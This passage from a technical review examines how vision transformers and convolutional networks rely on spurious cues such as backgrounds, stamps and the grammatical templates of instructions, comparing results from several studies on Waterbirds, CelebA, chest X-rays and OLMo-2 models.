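| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 96.3% | 85.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 6 million | 89.5% | 71.7% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 million | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 43 million | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 24 million | 92.1% | 75.1% |

At about 22 to 24 million parameters, the transformer was ten percentage points more accurate in the worst group. All the networks except the smallest transformer classified every training picture correctly, including the 240 exceptions. They could have memorised those exceptions, so only testing on new pictures can show whether a network learned to recognise the birds.

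The models ranked similarly on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task was to recognise grey hair, and about 80% of the grey-haired people in the training data were men. ViT-B/16 reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 89.8% for the largest BiT network. The smallest transformer again had no clear advantage, at 88.6%.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in an earlier version with the same title, pasted each bird onto both kinds of background and counted how often a correct prediction stayed the same when the background changed. ViT-B/16 kept its answer in 93.9% of cases and the largest BiT network in 92.9%. They also showed the networks landscapes without any bird, which a good classifier should be less confident about than pictures with birds. Given a random picture of each kind, ViT-B/16 was more confident about the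 one with the bird 91% of the time. The largest BiT network managed 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### How much comes from pretraining

Ghosal and Li repeated the comparison with networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has about a tenth as many images. They included two newer transformers, Swin and DeiT-III, and a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for the largest version of each.

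| Network | Type | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7% | 87.5% | 25.8 |
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 69.6% | 82.5% | 12.9 |
| BiT-R50x3 | Convolutional | 60.3% | 80.5% | 20.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1% | 76.7% | 10.6 |

With the smaller pretraining set, neither transformers nor convolutional networks were consistently ahead. With the larger one, both transformers in the table outperformed both convolutional networks. Without any pretraining, ViT and BiT both had a worst-group accuracy of at most 0.1%, even though they fitted the training images perfectly. Attention therefore gave an advantage here only with extensive pretraining.

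ImageNet-21k also has about twenty times as many categories as ImageNet-1k, so this comparison does not separate the effect of more images from the effect of more varied images. The distinction mattered in Kawata and colleagues' trigger task, where more sequences helped only if their gaps varied.

The transformers outperformed the BiT networks only when fine-tuning could change all their layers, so their advantage did not come from their pretrained features alone. When Ghosal and Li froze all the pretrained layers and trained only a final linear classifier, ViT-B/16 and the largest BiT network both scored 68.3% in the worst group. ViT-S/16 scored 35.9%, far below the 62.1% of the BiT network of similar size.

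Training details can reverse the ranking. In the 2022 version, the transformer DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B/16, reached only 44.6% after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, while the BiT networks scored between 60% and 65%. DeiT-III-Base, which has nearly the same architecture but a later training recipe, scored 69.6%. During fine-tuning, CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised the worst-group accuracy of DeiT-III-Small from 76.2% to 77.6% but lowered that of a BiT network from 75.1% to 40.8%. In the main comparison, the transformers also started with a learning rate ten times that of the BiT networks. The ten-point lead may therefore partly reflect differences in training.

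Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, fine-tuned four pretrained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which 127 of every 128 training pictures had a background that matched the label, then tested them on pictures with random backgrounds. Compared with training on unbiased data, error rose from 2.0% to 19.9% for DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, from 2.1% to 18.2% for the convolutional network ResNet-18, and from 0.8% to 10.9% for ConvNeXt-T, which is also convolutional. The transformer had no advantage over these two convolutional networks, although ConvNeXt-T is about five times its size.

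### The same architecture with different objectives

Keeping the architecture fixed isolates the effect of training more cleanly. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of ViT-B/16. The first learned from labels. The second, DINO, learned without labels by training one network to match another's output. The third, a masked autoencoder (MAE), learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

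Kang and colleagues removed one image patch at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in the right label fell. They divided the largest fall from removing a patch outside the labelled object by the largest fall from removing a patch inside it. Suppose confidence in the label "dog" starts at 0.90. If removing a patch of the dog lowers it to 0.80 and removing a patch with a watermark lowers it to 0.75, the ratio is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the object.

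On 26,317 ImageNet pictures that all three models classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for the model trained on labels, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. The training objective can therefore change how much a transformer uses the surroundings, even when the architecture is the same and the answers are all correct. On pictures that at least one model got wrong, the three averages were much closer, between 0.83 and 0.94.

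A patch outside the object is not always misleading. The category "space bar" had one of the highest ratios in every model, but a space bar is hard to recognise without the keyboard around it. Some other high ratios came from watermarks, a clearer example of a shortcut. In a smaller study of mammograms, Kang and colleagues also found that the models sometimes gave weight to areas outside the breast.

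### When counterexamples are scarce

A model trained on Waterbirds learns not to rely on the background from the images that break the usual pairing of bird and background. Ghosal and Li removed some of the 56 waterbirds on land from the training set, and worst-group accuracy fell in both types of network as they removed more. With 90% of these images gone, leaving about five, the BiT network was close to random guessing. The transformer of similar size did better but also made many errors.

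In another experiment, the researchers shrank the dataset but kept the proportions of the four groups the same. The background was therefore just as reliable a cue as before, but the model had fewer exceptions to learn from.

| Share of training set | Waterbirds on land | DeiT-III-Base, worst group | BiT-M-R50x3, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56 | 82.5% | 80.5% |
| 25% | 13 | 71.7% | 62.1% |
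| 10% | 5 | 60.6% | 52.2% |

How much a model relies on a correlation therefore depends on the number of exceptions as well as the correlation's strength, though this experiment also reduced the number of ordinary examples. Ghosal and Li conclude that transformers are more robust because they generalise better from the exceptions. The results fit this explanation, but transformers may also have learned more from the small dataset for some other reason.

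Exceptions also take longer to learn. When ViT-S/16 trained on the full dataset, the average loss was close to zero after 20 epochs, while the loss on the exceptions levelled off only after 40. Average test accuracy stopped improving after 30 epochs, but accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about epoch 50, so a researcher who watched only the average would have stopped too early. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR network similarly removed most of its loss by using the shortcut before it learned the intended rule.

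### Does attention itself make the difference?

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether long-range attention helps by preventing patches in the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 from attending beyond a certain distance. Only the class token could still attend everywhere. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as the permitted distance shrank. At a distance of two patches, the model failed completely on the smallest group, which suggests it was relying on the background.

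The researchers applied the restriction only during testing. The model had learned to use distant patches, so it might have done better if it had trained with the restriction. Swin, by contrast, has layers that limit attention to small windows from the start. After the larger pretraining, it scored 87.5% in the worst group, close to ViT-B/16 and ahead of DeiT-III, whose attention is unrestricted. A transformer therefore does not need global attention in every layer to resist this shortcut. The 2023 version of the study leaves out the distance experiment.

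Ghosal and Li also mapped attention by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers. In ViT-B/16, patches across the picture gave the most attention to parts of the bird, such as the beak and claws, even for a waterbird on land. In the much less accurate ViT-Ti/16, attention on such pictures went mostly to the background. The maps agree with the accuracies but cannot show whether the attention patterns caused the difference in accuracy or the reverse. A similar map for a BiT network, made with a method that needs no attention weights, also highlighted the background in a picture of a waterbird on land.

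### Sensitivity to a single token

Transformers also differ from other networks in how easily a change to one token alters their answer. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, add random noise to one patch of an image and check whether the prediction changes. They repeat this for every patch and average over many images. For an image with T patches, the sensitivity is

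S = (1/T) · Σ P(noise in patch t changes the prediction),

where the sum runs over all patches. A sensitivity of 0.08 means that noise in a randomly chosen patch changes the answer 8% of the time.

| Training data | Network | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | ViT-simple | 0.0014 |
| CIFAR-10 images | ViT-small | 0.0050 |
| CIFAR-10 images | ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 0.0827 |
| CIFAR-10 images | ConvMixer (convolutional, with patches) | 0.0829 |
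| CIFAR-10 images | DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 0.3673 |
| Sentence pairs (MRPC) | RoBERTa (transformer) | 0.002 |
| Sentence pairs (MRPC) | LSTM | 0.15 |

The networks compared on each dataset had similar training accuracy or the same number of layers. ConvMixer is a control because it also receives the image as patches but has no attention. Its sensitivity was as high as ResNet-18's, so dividing the image into patches does not explain the difference. On ImageNet, the difference between large pretrained networks was much smaller, with sensitivities of 0.019 for a vision transformer and 0.034 for ConvNeXt.

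This preference fits the transformer's trouble with parity, where changing any one bit changes the answer. The preference may be related to averaging over many tokens, which also dilutes attention in long flip-flop strings, but the experiments did not test that.

Low sensitivity helps against random damage to images. Vasudeva and colleagues found that vision transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks under almost every kind of blur, noise and weather effect they tested, and that training a transformer to be even less sensitive improved its accuracy further.

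The researchers used a synthetic test to study the effect of a misleading cue. They trained a one-layer attention model on sequences that contained two cues, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One was a single special token that marked the class, and the other was the class that most of the common tokens belonged to. At test time, the researchers replaced the special token with the one for the opposite class, so a model that relied on it would give the wrong answer.

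- In the first version, the special token appeared three times and the vote was 3 to 2. Changing one token could upset the vote but could not outweigh the special tokens. The model relied on the special tokens, and its test accuracy fell to 0%.
- In the second version, the special token appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5. Now the vote was harder to upset. The model relied on the vote, and its test accuracy stayed high.

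In both versions, attention moved to the cue that was harder to disturb, whether or not that cue still worked at test time. This could even favour the shortcut in a dataset like Waterbirds, since a background usually covers many patches and a beak only a few. Low sensitivity therefore does not explain the transformers' lead on that dataset.

### Five attention functions

In *Your Attention Matters* (2025), Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues trained vision transformers with five functions for turning attention scores into weights: softmax (the standard choice), sigmoid, linear, cosine and doubly stochastic attention.

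Softmax makes the weights that each patch gives out sum to 1. Doubly stochastic attention also makes the weights that each patch receives sum to 1, by rescaling the rows and columns of the weight matrix in turn until both conditions nearly hold. Suppose three patches each give 0.8 of their attention to the first patch and 0.1 to each of the other two. The first patch then receives 2.4 in total and the others 0.3 each. After rescaling, every weight is 1/3, so the first patch no longer receives more attention than the others.

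The researchers added artificial fog to the training images, the test images or both. They measured relative accuracy, which is a model's accuracy with fog as a percentage of its own accuracy without fog. When the training images had fog, doubly stochastic attention led the next best function by 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

| Dataset | Lead with fog in training only | Lead with fog in training and test | Accuracy with fog in both: doubly stochastic | Accuracy with fog in both: softmax |
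|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 48.5% | 52.0% |
| Imagenette | 0.1 | 3.8 | 75.2% | 73.0% |

On CIFAR-100, softmax was more accurate in absolute terms under every condition. Doubly stochastic attention looks better there only because it started from a lower accuracy without fog, 59.2% compared with 65% for softmax. Each result comes from a single training run, so leads of less than one point could easily be due to chance. Linear attention scored 1% on CIFAR-10 after training with fog. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so this looks more like a failed training run than a weakness of the attention function.

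The fog did not predict the label, so a model could not have used it as a shortcut, although the paper's subtitle mentions spurious correlations. A test on Waterbirds would show whether limiting the attention a patch can receive also limits reliance on misleading patches. The limit could also do harm, because it would equally restrict attention to the bird's beak.

### Where a trained network keeps a shortcut

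If a shortcut depended on a few attention heads, researchers could find and remove them. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested the broader idea that a shortcut depends on particular parts of a network. They divided each network into six blocks, trained some blocks on biased pictures and others on unbiased ones, and measured the error on unbiased test pictures. The blocks trained at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours throughout training.

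The three cues were a clearly visible digit stamped in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. In the table, "damage" is the extra error that biased training causes. The first two numeric columns show how much of the damage disappeared when only the first half of the network was trained on unbiased images, and the last two show how much disappeared when only the final layer was.

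| Cue | First half, DeiT-Ti | First half, ResNet-18 | Final layer, DeiT-Ti | Final layer, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped digit | 81% | 39% | 81% | 76% |
| Background | 51% | 37% | 69% | 67% |
| Gender | 16% | 7% | 85% | 80% |

Early layers matter most for a simple cue such as a stamped digit, and later layers matter most for gender. Retraining only the final layer on unbiased pictures removed most of the damage, even though all the earlier layers had learned from biased ones. The earlier layers must therefore still have contained much of the information needed for the intended rule, but the final layer had made little use of it.

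No single block explained the whole effect. In a further test with the stamped digit, one block came from a DeiT-Ti trained only on unbiased pictures, and the other five were trained around it on biased pictures. This removed at most 49% of the damage, and only 0.1% when the unbiased block was the final layer. In this test the earlier layers could adapt to the final layer, whereas in the table the final layer adapted to them. The separate figures for the six blocks add up to about 151%, so their contributions overlap. The convolutional networks showed the same general pattern, so this spreading of a shortcut across layers is not specific to attention.

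Hospitals often stamp text in the corner of a chest X-ray, and a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of ViT-B/16 and found what at first seems to be evidence of this shortcut. One head, in layer 8, placed 35% of its attention on a single corner patch of an X-ray, while no other head put more than about 12% on one patch.

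In 123 of 200 X-rays, this head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre of the image. To test whether the text caused this, the researchers painted over the corner with realistic tissue. The head's attention to the lungs then rose by an average factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others. The researchers found similar heads in two other vision transformers.

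They then disabled the head in a classifier fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. If the classifier had been using the corner text through this head, its predictions should have changed more often for the affected images than for the others.

| Heads disabled | Predictions changed, affected images | Predictions changed, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corner head | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
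| The corner head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other components carry the same information, so removing a few makes no specific difference. Another explanation is that the classifier never used the corner text for its diagnoses. The researchers painted over the text to see how attention changed, but did not report whether the diagnosis changed. The two additional heads are also weak evidence for a distributed shortcut, because the researchers selected them for focused attention, not for attending to the corner.

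The head was already present when the model had trained only on ImageNet and had not seen any X-rays. It responded to strong local contrast, which printed text produces, so it may be a general-purpose detector that also reacts to stamps. Fine-tuning on X-rays barely changed the share of affected images, from 61.5% to 62.5%, but this used only 200 images.

The two studies measure different things, so they need not conflict. A single head can detect a cue, but whether the model relies on it depends on many layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment is better evidence about shortcuts because it measures the loss of accuracy directly. It also suggests that retraining the final layer on unbiased data, where such data exist, is a more promising remedy than removing heads.

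### The grammar of an instruction

Text can contain cues that are harder to notice than a background or a stamp in an image. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues studied whether language models link the grammatical form of an instruction to its subject area. They describe this form as a template, which is a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most geography questions in the training data share one template, a model can learn to associate that template with geography regardless of the words.

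To create such a correlation on purpose, the researchers built a synthetic training set in which each subject area had its own template. The intended rule is to answer according to the meaning of the question, and the shortcut is to let the template indicate the subject. Both fit the training examples. The tests then separated form from meaning in two ways:

- They kept the template but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words. A model that understands the question should stop giving the original answer once the words no longer ask for it.
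- They kept the meaning but used a different template. A model that understands the question should still answer correctly.

"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same grammar as "Where is Paris located?" but no sensible meaning. Models often still answered "France". They often failed on sensible questions rephrased with an unfamiliar template.

The experiment used OLMo-2 language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to very small networks. According to the paper's abstract, the correlation can lower performance on questions about entities, such as people and places, with a mean of 0.51 ± 0.06. This could be either the remaining score or the amount lost, so the figure alone does not establish that performance halved.

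Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on part of FlanV2, a large collection of instructions and answers, and found signs of the same behaviour in OLMo-2-7B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence about the cause than the synthetic experiment, because the researchers did not control these models' training data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's, for instance, so outsiders cannot check whether templates and subjects were correlated in it. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

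Because every model in the study is a transformer, the results show that attention does not prevent a model from learning this shortcut, but not whether attention encourages it. Training a recurrent or state-space model on the same synthetic instructions would test this directly. To reduce the shortcut, the researchers recommend data with more varied grammar within each subject area, so that form no longer reveals the subject.
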